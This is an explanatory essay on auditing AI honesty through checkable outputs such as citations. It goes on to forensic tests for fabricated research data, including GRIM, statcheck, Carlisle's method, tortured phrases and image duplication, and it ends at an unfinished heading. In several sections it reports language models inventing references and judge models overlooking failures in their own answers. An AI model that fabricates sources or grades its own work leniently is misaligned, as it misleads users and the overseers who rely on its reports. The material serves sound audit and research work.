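# Auditing the honesty of deployed AI models through outputs that can be checked from outside

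## What makes a model's output checkable from outside?

People now use chatbots to draft scientific papers, court filings, software and medical advice, and some of what the chatbots produce is false. How often this happens in real use, as opposed to researchers' tests, is hard to find out because outsiders do not see most of the conversations. An outside auditor therefore has to take particular items from published text and compare them with an independent record.

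Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about back pain. The reply includes the sentence "Your pain can be very tiring" and cites L. Marwick and T. Oyelade, "Night pain and recovery after lumbar strain", *Journal of Applied Spinal Care*, 2019. The paper, its authors and the journal are invented for this example. Anyone can find this out in a minute by searching for the title in a citation index. The search requires no medical knowledge, and a program can run it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar automated search on 111 million references from 2.5 million papers.

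The sentence about pain is very probably true, but more computing could not confirm it because there is no register of how tired patients are. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives it as an example of an unverifiable claim, alongside "I spoke with your doctor". That second claim would almost certainly be false if a chatbot made it, but checking it against a medical library would not show this.

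Naturally verifiable artifacts are discrete items, such as bibliographic references, that a model produces in ordinary use and that an outsider can check with little effort against an independent record, called the registry. The registry for a reference is a citation index. For other items, it may be a package repository or a court database.

### Fabrication, truthfulness and honesty

A reference to a paper that nobody wrote is a fabrication, meaning content presented as real that corresponds to nothing real. The word is an accusation in research-misconduct cases, but when applied to a model's output it describes only the output, whatever the cause or intent.

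Hallucination is a looser term. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adopts a definition that covers nonsensical text and text unfaithful to the source material. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* treats the share of wrong answers on a factual test as the hallucination rate. The broad sense, plausible but false output, is the most useful for audits, which leaves open whether the model could have answered correctly.

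Truthfulness and honesty describe the model's behaviour across many statements. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define them like this:

$$\text{Truthful} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{is true}(S))$$

$$\text{Honest} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

A truthful system states only what is true, and an honest one states only what it believes. In practice truthfulness comes in degrees, and a system that states nothing is trivially both truthful and honest. Suppose the Marwick and Oyelade reference had slipped into a real paper's bibliography, and a model had learned it from there in training. The model might then repeat a falsehood that it believes, which would be untruthful but honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses honest mistakes of this kind, and attributes differences between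 truthfulness and honesty to the information an agent has access to and to a faulty model of the world.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's statement S, its belief B and the ground truth T. Accuracy compares B with T. A lie is a statement S that differs from B, made with the intent that someone believe it. Checking a statement against a reference compares S with T but doesn't measure B, so a failed check is direct evidence about truthfulness and only indirect evidence about honesty. The paper argues that many tests presented as honesty tests in fact measure accuracy.

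An auditor usually cannot see what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. A partial solution is to also count a model as dishonest when its statements contradict evidence in front of it, such as a document it has just opened, because an auditor can sometimes see that evidence too. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as the standard to enforce, partly because it does not require deciding what it means for an AI system to believe something.

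### Why laboratory rates do not carry over

Researchers can ask models for references and count how many are fabricated. Zhao and colleagues reviewed experiments of this kind from 2023 to 2025 and found fabrication rates from 19.9% to 91.4%.

Some of the spread comes from differences between models. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten commercially available models the same prompts and found rates from 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5). But the wording of the request matters a great deal as well. All ten models fabricated more when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" references than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. (Naser's pooled rates for the two wordings, 74.1% and 55.0%, both lie above the 42% for the whole dataset, so they cannot between them cover all of it. The direction of the effect is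 safer to rely on than its level.)

Chen Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, kept 144 questions fixed and varied only the instructions. With plain instructions, the lookup confirmed that 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references existed. Adding a requirement to cite papers from a given range of years lowered the figure to 11.9%, while asking for a survey of the field raised it to 47.5%.

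So no model has a single fabrication rate. If $r_i$ is the rate for requests of type $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of all references that come from such requests, the rate in deployment is

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

A laboratory can measure $r_i$ for the requests it thinks of, but it does not know their weights. Zhao, Tang and Qian also ran their models without a search tool, while many deployed products search the web. People usually check, edit and discard some of a model's output before publishing a text, so Zhao's team treats the experimental rates as a likely upper bound.

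Developers give similar warnings about their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on deliberately difficult conversations and adds that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The warning is about safety violations, but it would apply to any test built from hard cases.

Developers can estimate how a model will behave in deployment more accurately than outsiders can. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replaced the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations with one from the unreleased model and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this method generally outperforms traditional evaluations and avoids most of the cues that could reveal to the model that it is being tested.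 However, the conversations are private, and OpenAI concedes that outside evaluators generally cannot access such evidence.

### Grading ordinary prose

An outsider with a million real conversations would still have to decide which sentences in them are false, and the first difficulty is how to count claims. The usual method breaks an answer into small claims and checks each one. Huang and colleagues applied three versions of this method to the same 300 medical answers and got averages of 28.6, 13.6 and 3.9 claims per answer. If two claims in an average answer were false under all three versions, the error rate would be 7% with the first version and 51% with the third.

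Someone then has to judge each claim. Human raters are expensive, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists other weaknesses: a bias towards authority, a tendency to overlook misinformation, and difficulty with long or complex outputs. A cheaper option is to have another language model grade the claims. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) summarises evidence that such judges give higher scores to longer answers and to whichever answer comes first.

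Self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favor its own answers, is the more awkward bias for an audit. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested for it using criteria that a program can verify, such as an instruction to write without commas, so that the correct verdict did not depend on taste. When an answer failed a criterion, a judge could still be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the judge had written the answer itself. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, but it was about 20 times more likely to overlook a failure in its own code than in code from unrelated models. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't rule out self-preference. Using a panel of several models as judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

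Citation audits still rely on model judges for some steps. Zhenyue Zhao's team, for example, used GPT-4o-mini to set aside references to non-academic sources. But the audits determine whether a paper exists by looking for a match in a database.

### Conditions for a useful artifact

The items being checked have to be discrete, so that an auditor can count the total as well as the failures. For example, a reference list has a definite number of entries, but there is no definite number of claims in a paragraph of medical advice.

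The output also has to appear without prompting from the auditor. Models do not add references unasked. Naser put 3,030 questions to ten models without requesting references and got no formal citations. But users ask for references, or write in genres that require them. An audit of users' finished papers therefore reflects the mix of requests that users actually make, and there was no test for the model to recognise when it wrote the references.

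The registry must be nearly complete, because a real paper missing from it will look fabricated. Naser ran a web search on 75 references that the database lookup had classed as fabricated and found that 8 were real. The registry must also be independent of the models, which is not guaranteed. Zhao and colleagues found non-existent papers listed in Google Scholar because other papers had cited them.

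The time each check takes limits how many outputs an audit can cover. Naser's lookups took a median of 1.2 seconds per reference across three databases, so a single connection could check a million references in about two weeks.

Finally, careful people should almost never fail the check, because otherwise a failure would mean very little. Competent authors often misspell names and get page numbers wrong, so those mistakes are weak evidence. But Zhao and colleagues put the expected rate of citations to nonexistent papers in careful scholarly work at near zero.

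### Existence, support and internal consistency

An existence check asks only whether the thing named is there. It sounds like a yes-or-no matter, but titles come with typing errors and missing subtitles, so programs work with degrees of similarity. Zhao, Tang and Qian scored each candidate match as

$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v$$

where $t$, $a$, $y$ and $v$ measure agreement in title, authors, year and venue on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.85 or more counts as existing and a score below 0.60 as fabricated, with everything between them "unresolved". A reference with the right title and year but the wrong authors and journal scores 0.75, and lands in the middle.

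A support check tests whether an existing source makes the claim it is cited for. This requires the source's full text and a judgement about its meaning, so it has all the difficulties of grading prose. Zhao and colleagues regard real papers cited for claims they do not make as the more common problem, and one that still lacks a reliable detector.

An auditor can check internal consistency without a registry by comparing parts of the output with one another. For example, a page range should not run backwards, and the shares in a table should not add up to 130%. Earlier work cited by Zhao, Tang and Qian found that invented references often contain details that contradict each other. An inconsistency proves that something in the item is wrong, but not which part. Carefully invented items can also be consistent, so passing the check proves little.

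### Flags, precision, recall and baseline rates

An automatic check flags items that need examination, but a flag doesn't establish that an item is fabricated. Zhao, Tang and Qian tested their program by checking 100 references by hand. The program had labelled 33 as fabricated, and 29 of those were, so its precision (the share of flagged items that are fabricated) was 29/33, or 88%. The sample contained 45 fabricated references in all, so the program's recall (the share of fabricated items that it flags) was 29/45, or 64%.

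The other 16 were sitting among the 35 "unresolved" references. Had the program flagged those 35 as well, it would have caught all 45 fabrications, at the price of 23 flags on references that the researchers had not found to be fabricated. Precision would have dropped to 45/68, or 66%. (The researchers drew the sample by label, so the recall figure depends on the mix they chose and need not hold for the full set.)

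Precision also depends heavily on how rare fabrication is. Suppose models invented 200 of 100,000 references. A lookup catches 180 of these but also flags 1% of the real ones, because of typing errors and gaps in the index. Of its 1,178 flags, 998 are false alarms, so its precision is about 15%. One such flag is not enough evidence to accuse an author.

The total is still useful if the auditor knows the baseline rate, the share of items that failed before language models were in wide use or that fail for innocent reasons. Suppose the same lookup used to flag 1,000 of every 100,000 references. The excess is then 178, a decent estimate of the 200 invented references, even though the auditor cannot tell which ones they are. Zhao and colleagues use this method. The estimate is reliable only if nothing else has changed the baseline in the meantime.

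### Science as the easiest domain

Zhao and colleagues argue that citations are a rare case of text with a clear ground truth, because each reference is a discrete item that can be looked up and either corresponds to a publication or does not. They think science is probably the easiest domain in which to find and remove hallucinated content, since it has comprehensive indexes, strong citation norms, and layers of editors and reviewers. They conclude that if invented references are published even there, the same class of error is likely to be more common in government reports, legal filings, clinical notes and journalism.

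The point about measurability is hard to dispute, since there is no index of true sentences for checking a claim from a policy memo. The point about frequency is a conjecture. Weaker checking lets more errors survive, but the initial number of errors depends on how much people in a field rely on models and what they ask them for, and scientists probably ask for references more than most. Legal filings are also an odd fit for the list, because courts publish decisions under citations that outsiders can look up, and opposing lawyers have a strong reason to do so.

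## How did investigators catch fabricated research by checking its numbers?

Investigators were finding false data in scientific papers long before chatbots wrote any of them. They rarely had a registry to check numbers against, so they checked whether the numbers were consistent with each other. For example, only some combinations of mean, sample size and standard deviation are possible. Most of the tests need only the published paper, and they apply equally to numbers that a language model writes.

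### Means that no data could produce

Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced the simplest of these tests in *The GRIM Test* (2016). GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. The test applies to means of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Whole numbers add up to a whole number, so the mean of $N$ of them must be a whole number divided by $N$.

Suppose a paper reports that 28 people gave whole-number ratings with an average of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 28 × 5.19 is 145.32. The nearest possible totals, 145 and 146, give means of 5.18 and 5.21, so either the reported mean or the sample size is wrong.

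The test loses power as the sample grows, because the possible means of $N$ whole numbers lie $1/N$ apart. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 two-decimal values between one whole number and the next are possible, so an invented mean has about a 28% chance of passing. With 90 people the chance is 90%, and with 100 or more every two-decimal mean passes. Questionnaires with several items weaken the test further. If 28 people each answer four items and the paper reports the average of all the answers, that average comes from 112 whole numbers, so GRIM can't show that it is wrong.

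Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and found 71 that they could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several.

The position of impossible means in a table hints at their cause. A single one may be a typing error. A column of them suggests that the stated sample size for that group is wrong, and a row suggests that some people skipped a question. Investigators using GRIM found many impossible means in a series of papers on pizza buffets from Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University. The raw data later showed that the researchers had often misstated sample sizes and miscalculated values.

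GRIM covers only means. As Allard recounts, Jordan Anaya extended the idea to standard deviations a few months later, in a test called GRIMMER. Its basis is that the squares of whole numbers also add up to a whole number. Take ten answers with a mean of 3.50 and a reported standard deviation (SD) of 1.30. The answers sum to 35, and the sum of their squares is

$$\sum x^2 = (N-1)\,\mathrm{SD}^2 + \frac{(\sum x)^2}{N} = 9 \times 1.69 + 122.5 = 137.71$$

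A reported SD of 1.30, allowing for rounding, requires a sum of squares between 137.59 and 137.83. The sum of squares must be a whole number, and that range contains none. It must also be odd, because the values add up to 35 and a whole number is odd exactly when its square is odd. The nearest odd numbers, 137 and 139, give SDs of 1.27 and 1.35. The reported SD is therefore impossible, although the mean passes GRIM.

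### Rebuilding the data from the summary

Summary statistics can be mathematically possible and still describe very strange data. *Recovering data from summary statistics* (Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called SPRITE, which constructs data sets that match a reported mean, SD, range and sample size. For 100 answers with a mean of 4.5, the program starts with any 100 permitted values that add up to 450. It then adjusts the values until the SD matches, for instance by raising one answer and lowering another by the same amount, which changes the spread but not the mean.

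For example, suppose 20 people answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 1.30 and an SD of 1.34. Only one data set produces both figures, with nineteen people answering 1 and one person answering 7. If the paper presents this as a shift in the whole group's opinion, a reader has good reason to question that claim. Usually many data sets fit, and the investigator looks for oddities that they all share. The R package *rsprite2*, available on CRAN, implements the method. It also handles questionnaires with several items and lets the user fix how often particular answers occur.

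### Recomputing p-values

Psychologists mostly draw their conclusions from p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. Papers normally report it beside the two numbers that determine it, a test statistic and its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size), so a reader can recompute it. If a paper reports "t(28) = 1.70, p < .05", the correct p-value is about 0.10, and the claim of significance is wrong.

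The R program statcheck checks reported p-values automatically. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran it on 30,717 articles from eight journals. The program converts each article to plain text, finds results written in American Psychological Association (APA) style, recomputes each p-value and compares it with the reported one. A mismatch is called an "inconsistency", or a "gross inconsistency" if the two values fall on opposite sides of 0.05.

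Statcheck's comparison allows for rounding and for one-sided tests. The result "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05" looks wrong because the recomputed p-value is .055, but statcheck accepts it because a true t of 2.05 would round to the same figure and give .0498. One-sided tests count only effects in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. Statcheck accepts a result that would be correct as a one-sided test if the article contains "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" anywhere. Even the t(28) = 1.70 example would pass in such an article, since half of 0.10 is 0.05 and the rounding allowance covers the small remaining difference.

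Statcheck found 258,105 readable results in 16,695 of the articles. Of those articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had a gross one. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency but one of the lowest error rates per p-value, because its articles contain so many p-values.

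Errors were somewhat more common where they helped the authors. Among results reported as significant, 1.56% were grossly inconsistent, compared with 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that authors may round p-values down on purpose, that they may not double-check results they hoped for, or that journals may prefer to publish papers in which accidental errors made results significant. The data don't show which of these explanations is right. The error rates did not rise between 1985 and 2013, which counts against the idea that sloppy or dishonest reporting was spreading.

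### The dispute over statcheck's false alarms

In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, one of Nuijten's co-authors, ran statcheck on more than 50,000 psychology papers and posted the results on PubPeer, a website then known mainly for exposing forged data. Two of the papers were by Thomas Schmidt, an experimental psychologist, who checked the flagged results by hand in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016). He found 4 real mistakes among the 18 results flagged in one paper and only 1 among the 17 flagged in the other.

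Most of the false alarms had the same cause. Some experimental designs violate an assumption of the standard test, so careful authors correct the p-value upwards but usually still report the original degrees of freedom. Statcheck recomputes the p-value from those degrees of freedom, gets a smaller number and reports an inconsistency. It doesn't flag authors who neglect the correction, so for these designs the check can penalise good practice.

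Nuijten's team had known of the problem but thought it negligible, because they had found the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction, in only 0.3% of their articles. Schmidt found it in 7.6% of a personal collection of about 800 papers. In a second evaluation, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), the team then conceded that corrections are more common than they had estimated, but concluded that corrections do not explain psychology's high error rates.

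The evaluation put statcheck's sensitivity (recall) between 85.3% and 100%, but Schmidt reanalysed the same data and got 51.8%. Both can be right, because Schmidt counted as misses the inconsistencies estimated to lie among the 435 results, out of 1,120, that statcheck had failed to read. Without them, statcheck caught 29 of 34 inconsistencies, or 85.3%. The higher figure measures how well statcheck catches inconsistencies in results it can read, while a reader who wants to know how many it catches in a whole paper will find the lower one closer.

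In a separate test, *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) compared statcheck's output for 252 results with the researchers' own coding. Statcheck missed no errors and raised 5 false alarms, 3 of them because of corrections.

| Material checked | Results flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First paper checked by Schmidt | 18 | 4 | 22% |
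| Second paper checked by Schmidt | 17 | 1 | 6% |
| 2017 validity data, as reanalysed by Schmidt | 48 | 29 | 60% |
| *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* | 34 | 29 | 85% |

The first two rows cover a complainant's own papers, so they are not typical. But they show that precision depends on the kind of study as well as the program, and that an average from one literature is a poor guide to any particular paper.

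Missed results are a more persistent weakness. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested the program on 187 short strings. It ignored a result with a semicolon where APA style has a comma, and it ignored correlations above 1, which a checker should flag as impossible. It also misread unfamiliar statistics. When given results labelled with each letter of the alphabet in upper and lower case, it treated 43 of them as chi-square tests. Böschen concludes that nobody should use it to detect irregularities. That seems too strong for journals that enforce APA style, and Böschen accepts that the restriction to that style may matter less there.

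Journals have used statcheck mainly before publication, when a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an author's time. The publisher PsychOpen has run it on all accepted articles since 2017. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compares more than 7,000 articles from two journals that adopted it and two similar journals that did not. Inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that adopted it. The journals chose whether to adopt it, so other reforms at the adopting journals may explain part of the fall.

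### Groups that are too alike or too different

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, developed a test for fabricated data in randomised medical trials. In these trials, chance decides who receives the treatment, so any difference between the groups in age, weight or blood pressure before treatment is due to chance. The p-values for these differences should therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 1. People who invent a trial may try to make the groups look similar, but they are unlikely to think about how the p-values are spread, so their groups can easily come out too alike or too different.

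One variable proves nothing, so Carlisle combines them. Brown (2017), in *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs*, sets out the usual formula. Each p-value $p_i$ becomes a score $z_i$ on the normal curve, and the $k$ scores are added and rescaled:

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i, \qquad z_i = \Phi^{-1}(p_i), \qquad p_{\text{trial}} = 1 - \Phi(Z)$$

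Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In Brown's example, five baseline comparisons have p-values of .95, .84, .43, .75 and .92. Their z-scores add up to 4.54, and dividing by √5 gives 2.03, which corresponds to a combined p-value of .021. In this version of the formula, a combined value near 0 means the groups are suspiciously alike, and a value near 1 means they are suspiciously different. Another example, in which nine of ten comparisons have p-values above .5, gives a combined value of .0018.

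*Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (Carlisle, 2017) applied the method to 5,087 trials from eight journals. By chance alone, 10% of trials should fall within 0.05 of either end of the scale. The figure was 15.2% among unretracted trials and 43% among the 72 retracted trials. At a stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000, the test flagged 82 unretracted trials, compared with about one expected by chance, but only 8 of the 72 retracted trials. Not all retractions are for false data, but the strict test evidently misses many trials with false data.

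Chance is a poor explanation for the 82. They could be the result of fraud, but also of real trials that don't meet the formula's assumptions. The formula treats the variables as independent, but patients' characteristics rarely are. It assumes simple randomisation, but many trials deliberately balance the groups on age or sex, which makes them more alike than chance would. It also assumes that the printed numbers are accurate.

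Brown examined three of the flagged trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found a likely innocent explanation for each. A hepatitis trial listed two liver scores and their total as three separate variables. Dropping the total raised the combined p-value from .00002 to .001, which is still low. In an epilepsy trial, one group's average IQ of 92.0 looked like an error, because replacing it with 103.0 reproduced the p-value printed in the article. A trial of psoriasis treatments had apparently labelled standard deviations as standard errors, which implied that patients' ages had a standard deviation of about 80 years. Correcting the label raised the combined p-value from .006 to about .79, which is unremarkable. Three trials are a small sample, as Brown points out, and Brown chose ones with few variables, where a single error has the most influence.

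Yes-or-no variables such as sex cause a different problem because their p-values are calculated from counts. Only certain p-values can occur, so they are not evenly spread even in an honest trial. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle’s method for dichotomous variables* (2022) explains that applying the method to these variables gives combined p-values that are wrong by orders of magnitude. The statistics blog post *Testing baseline tables in trials for signs of fraud* reproduces the resulting false positives in simulated trials and proposes a Bayesian test instead.

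Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials* reports that Carlisle's 2017 analysis identified suspect data in 90 trials, and that journals have since retracted at least 10 of the papers and corrected six. His method also exposed papers by Schietroma's group that had informed World Health Organization guidelines on giving patients extra oxygen around surgery. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* reports that those papers have been retracted and the guidelines revised.

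### What the raw data reveal

All these tests use only a few summary figures. A typical trial report gives means and SDs for about five baseline variables, while the spreadsheet behind it holds thousands of values. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020, some with patient-level data and some without. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough that a journal would have retracted it.

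| | With patient data (153 trials) | Without patient data (373 trials) |
|---|---:|---:|
| False data found | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Judged "zombie" | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle used simple methods, such as colouring duplicate cells in Excel, sorting rows, looking for repeated sequences and counting final digits. In one spreadsheet of 536 rows, sorting the patients by age, height and weight revealed copied blocks. Occasionally, summary figures alone were enough. One trial reported 32 percentages based on counts of patients, and every count was even. If odd and even counts were equally likely, that would happen about once in four billion trials.

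The comparison is not an experiment, but selection of suspicious trials explains little of the gap. Carlisle at first requested data only for trials that already looked suspicious. In spring 2019, the journal began routinely requesting data for trials from the seven countries that submitted the most. Before the change, 8 of the 16 spreadsheets contained false data; afterwards, about 43% of 137 did. Differences between countries may explain more of the gap. Carlisle also judged the trials alone, knowing where each came from, and acknowledges possible bias against submissions from China and Egypt.

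Baseline p-values could not have adequately replaced the spreadsheets. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had a combined baseline p-value above .01, so an editor who requested spreadsheets only for trials below that threshold would have missed 84% of them.

Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the journal's submissions from the last year of this period. The original investigations had judged 35 of them bad enough to warrant retraction, and patient data had been available for all 35. Little else reliably distinguished these trials from the others. The study is not an independent replication of Carlisle's result, because it uses largely the same trials and judgements.

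*Anaesthesia* has since widened its requests. *Ask, and it shall be given you* describes how, for nine months from June 2023, the editors requested patient data and statistical code for every trial sent for peer review. People who combine published trials into reviews usually don't have such data. In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), including Brown, tested a set of checks for them on Cochrane reviews, which are widely used summaries of medical evidence. The checks are part of a project called INSPECT-SR. Statisticians have also been developing tests for trials run at several centres, which look for a centre where variables correlate differently than at the others.

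### Why the reports speak of inconsistencies

Brown, Heathers and Nuijten's team all call a failed check an "inconsistency", which is accurate because the arithmetic does not identify which number is wrong. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of an author who types F(2,56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03. Statcheck then reports a gross inconsistency in the p-value, even though the p-value is correct.

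Innocent causes are also very common. Half of the psychology papers failed GRIM or statcheck where those tests applied, but few people believe that half of psychologists commit fraud. On the *statcheck* web page, Nuijten says most of the inconsistencies are small and probably come from copy-paste mistakes. Some are deliberate. In one survey, about 20% of psychologists admitted to having rounded a p-value down, but readers can't tell from the paper whether a p-value was rounded down or mistyped.

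In the PubPeer episode, readers missed the distinction between an error and misconduct. Schmidt complained that authors could not tell whether they were receiving a friendly reminder about typing or an accusation of misconduct. The German Psychological Society demanded the deletion of all incorrect entries.

Carlisle uses blunter language, but defines false data regardless of whether the authors knew. Even an extremely small p-value does not prove deceit. PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had a baseline p-value below 10⁻²¹, and the journal retracted it, but Carlisle lists it as the one earlier case of false data that was not due to deceit. In another trial, Carlisle noticed repeated sequences of numbers only at the fourth revision of the paper. The authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data for them.

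## How did investigators catch fabrication in wording, images and gene sequences?

Investigators have found ways to screen papers' wording, images and lists of laboratory materials for fabrication, as well as their numbers, in some cases across most of the published literature. Much of what they find probably comes from paper mills, businesses that write fake papers and sell them to researchers who need publications.

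### Tortured phrases

Publishers run manuscripts through software that looks for copied text. To avoid detection, some authors put other people's paragraphs through a text spinner, a website that swaps words for synonyms. Spinners don't recognise technical terms, so "artificial intelligence" can come out as "counterfeit consciousness", and "random forest", a machine-learning method, as "arbitrary timberland". Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) named these oddities in the title of their paper, *Tortured phrases*. They found the first examples by chance, then found more by searching for papers that contained the ones they knew. When they fed the correct terms to Spinbot, a free spinner, it returned the same odd phrases.

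Poor English is an unlikely explanation. Authors who have read and cited papers on neural networks know what neural networks are called.

In May 2021 the three searched for 30 of the phrases, and the Elsevier journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matching articles. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. They also ran a detector of machine-written text on 389 abstracts from papers the journal had accepted in under 30 days, and 81% scored at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3% in a large sample from Elsevier journals. But 36% of a set of Chinese abstracts translated into English with Google Translate scored as high, so a high score might only mean that the author had used a translator. A tortured phrase is better evidence, because a reader can see it and work out which term it replaced.

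Cabanac now runs the Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that searches for such phrases in Dimensions, an index of about 130 million articles. Some of its search terms are plain phrases. Others require two phrases in the same article, or several words close together, which catches variants. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* gives the number of articles that each search finds:

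| Search | Expected term | Articles found |
|---|---|---:|
| "surface region" and "surface area" | surface area | 38,686 |
| "malignant growth" and "cancer" | cancer | 19,626 |
| "test arrangement" | test set | 12,038 |
| "huge information" | big data | 7,961 |
| "profound learning" and "deep learning" | deep learning | 3,517 |

Many of these matches must be innocent, since an engineer may well write "test arrangement" and a doctor may call a cancer a malignant growth. So the screener lists an article only if it contains at least five of the phrases or one that is unmistakable, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". These are 3% of the articles with at least one match, according to the Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*. The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025) reports that by January 2025, nearly 19,000 articles contained at least five tortured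 phrases.

The search itself makes mistakes. *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, describes a second program that looks for the same phrases directly in the text of articles from the publisher Hindawi. It flagged 2,455 articles, and the screener had flagged 1,948 of those, an overlap of 58% between the two sets. The team then checked 200 results by hand. Both searches were right about 100 of them, 48 were false positives caused by the index and the way the screener queries it, and 52 were articles that the new program had missed, partly because it skipped tables and references.

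A person has to check even correct matches, because a paper may only be quoting the tortured phrases. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) quotes so many that its author expects the screener to flag it. People also have to approve new search terms. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024) uses a language model to look for word sequences that seem out of place. Its best method had a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.61, so about four in ten of the suggestions were ordinary phrases that an expert would have to reject.

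### Duplicated images

Biologists often publish photographs as data. A Western blot, for example, shows proteins as dark bands on a pale background. If the same photograph appears twice in a paper, labeled as the result of two different experiments, at least one label is wrong. Looking for such repeats tests a paper's internal consistency.

In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) checked 20,621 papers from 40 journals for duplicated images. Elisabeth Bik screened all of them by eye, using only the colour adjustment on an ordinary computer. The other two then examined every paper she had picked out, and the team counted only the 90.4% on which all three agreed. They found inappropriate duplications in 782 papers, or 3.8% of those screened.

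They sorted the papers into three categories:

- **Simple duplication** (29.4%): the same picture appears twice, unchanged. An author may have inserted the wrong file.
- **Duplication with repositioning** (45.5%): someone has shifted, rotated or mirrored the second copy.
- **Duplication with alteration** (25.1%): someone has copied parts of a picture, such as single bands or groups of cells, or covered parts up.

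Repositioning and alteration take some effort, so Bik and colleagues consider them more likely to be misconduct, though they could not establish anyone's intent. Authors who had published one paper with duplicated images were more likely to have published others. The team checked 2,425 further papers by the same first and last authors and found duplications in 11.1%, about three times the original rate. The higher rate could come from dishonesty or from habitually careless filing.

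The rate of inappropriate image duplication depends heavily on what counts as inappropriate. An earlier survey of 120 cancer papers had reported duplicated images in 24.2%. Bik and colleagues screened 427 papers from the same three journals and found a rate of 6.8%, lower largely because they did not count cases where authors showed the same experiment twice. Rates in later surveys vary just as widely. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* found problems in 40% of the papers it sampled on a type of bleeding around the brain. It also cites rates of 6.1% for a cell biology journal and 16% for a toxicology journal.

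Bik and colleagues looked only for duplicates within a paper, because nobody can remember the images in millions of other papers. Software can compare images across papers, and the American Society for Microbiology now uses a program called Imagetwin to screen manuscripts before publication. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* includes overlaps with previously published articles in what it counts as duplication. The published literature then works as a registry, and a match suggests a problem. Early screening seems to help even without software. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, which was already inspecting images before publication, had the lowest rate of duplication in Bik's survey, at 0.3%, while the highest was 12.4%.

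### Gene sequences looked up in a database

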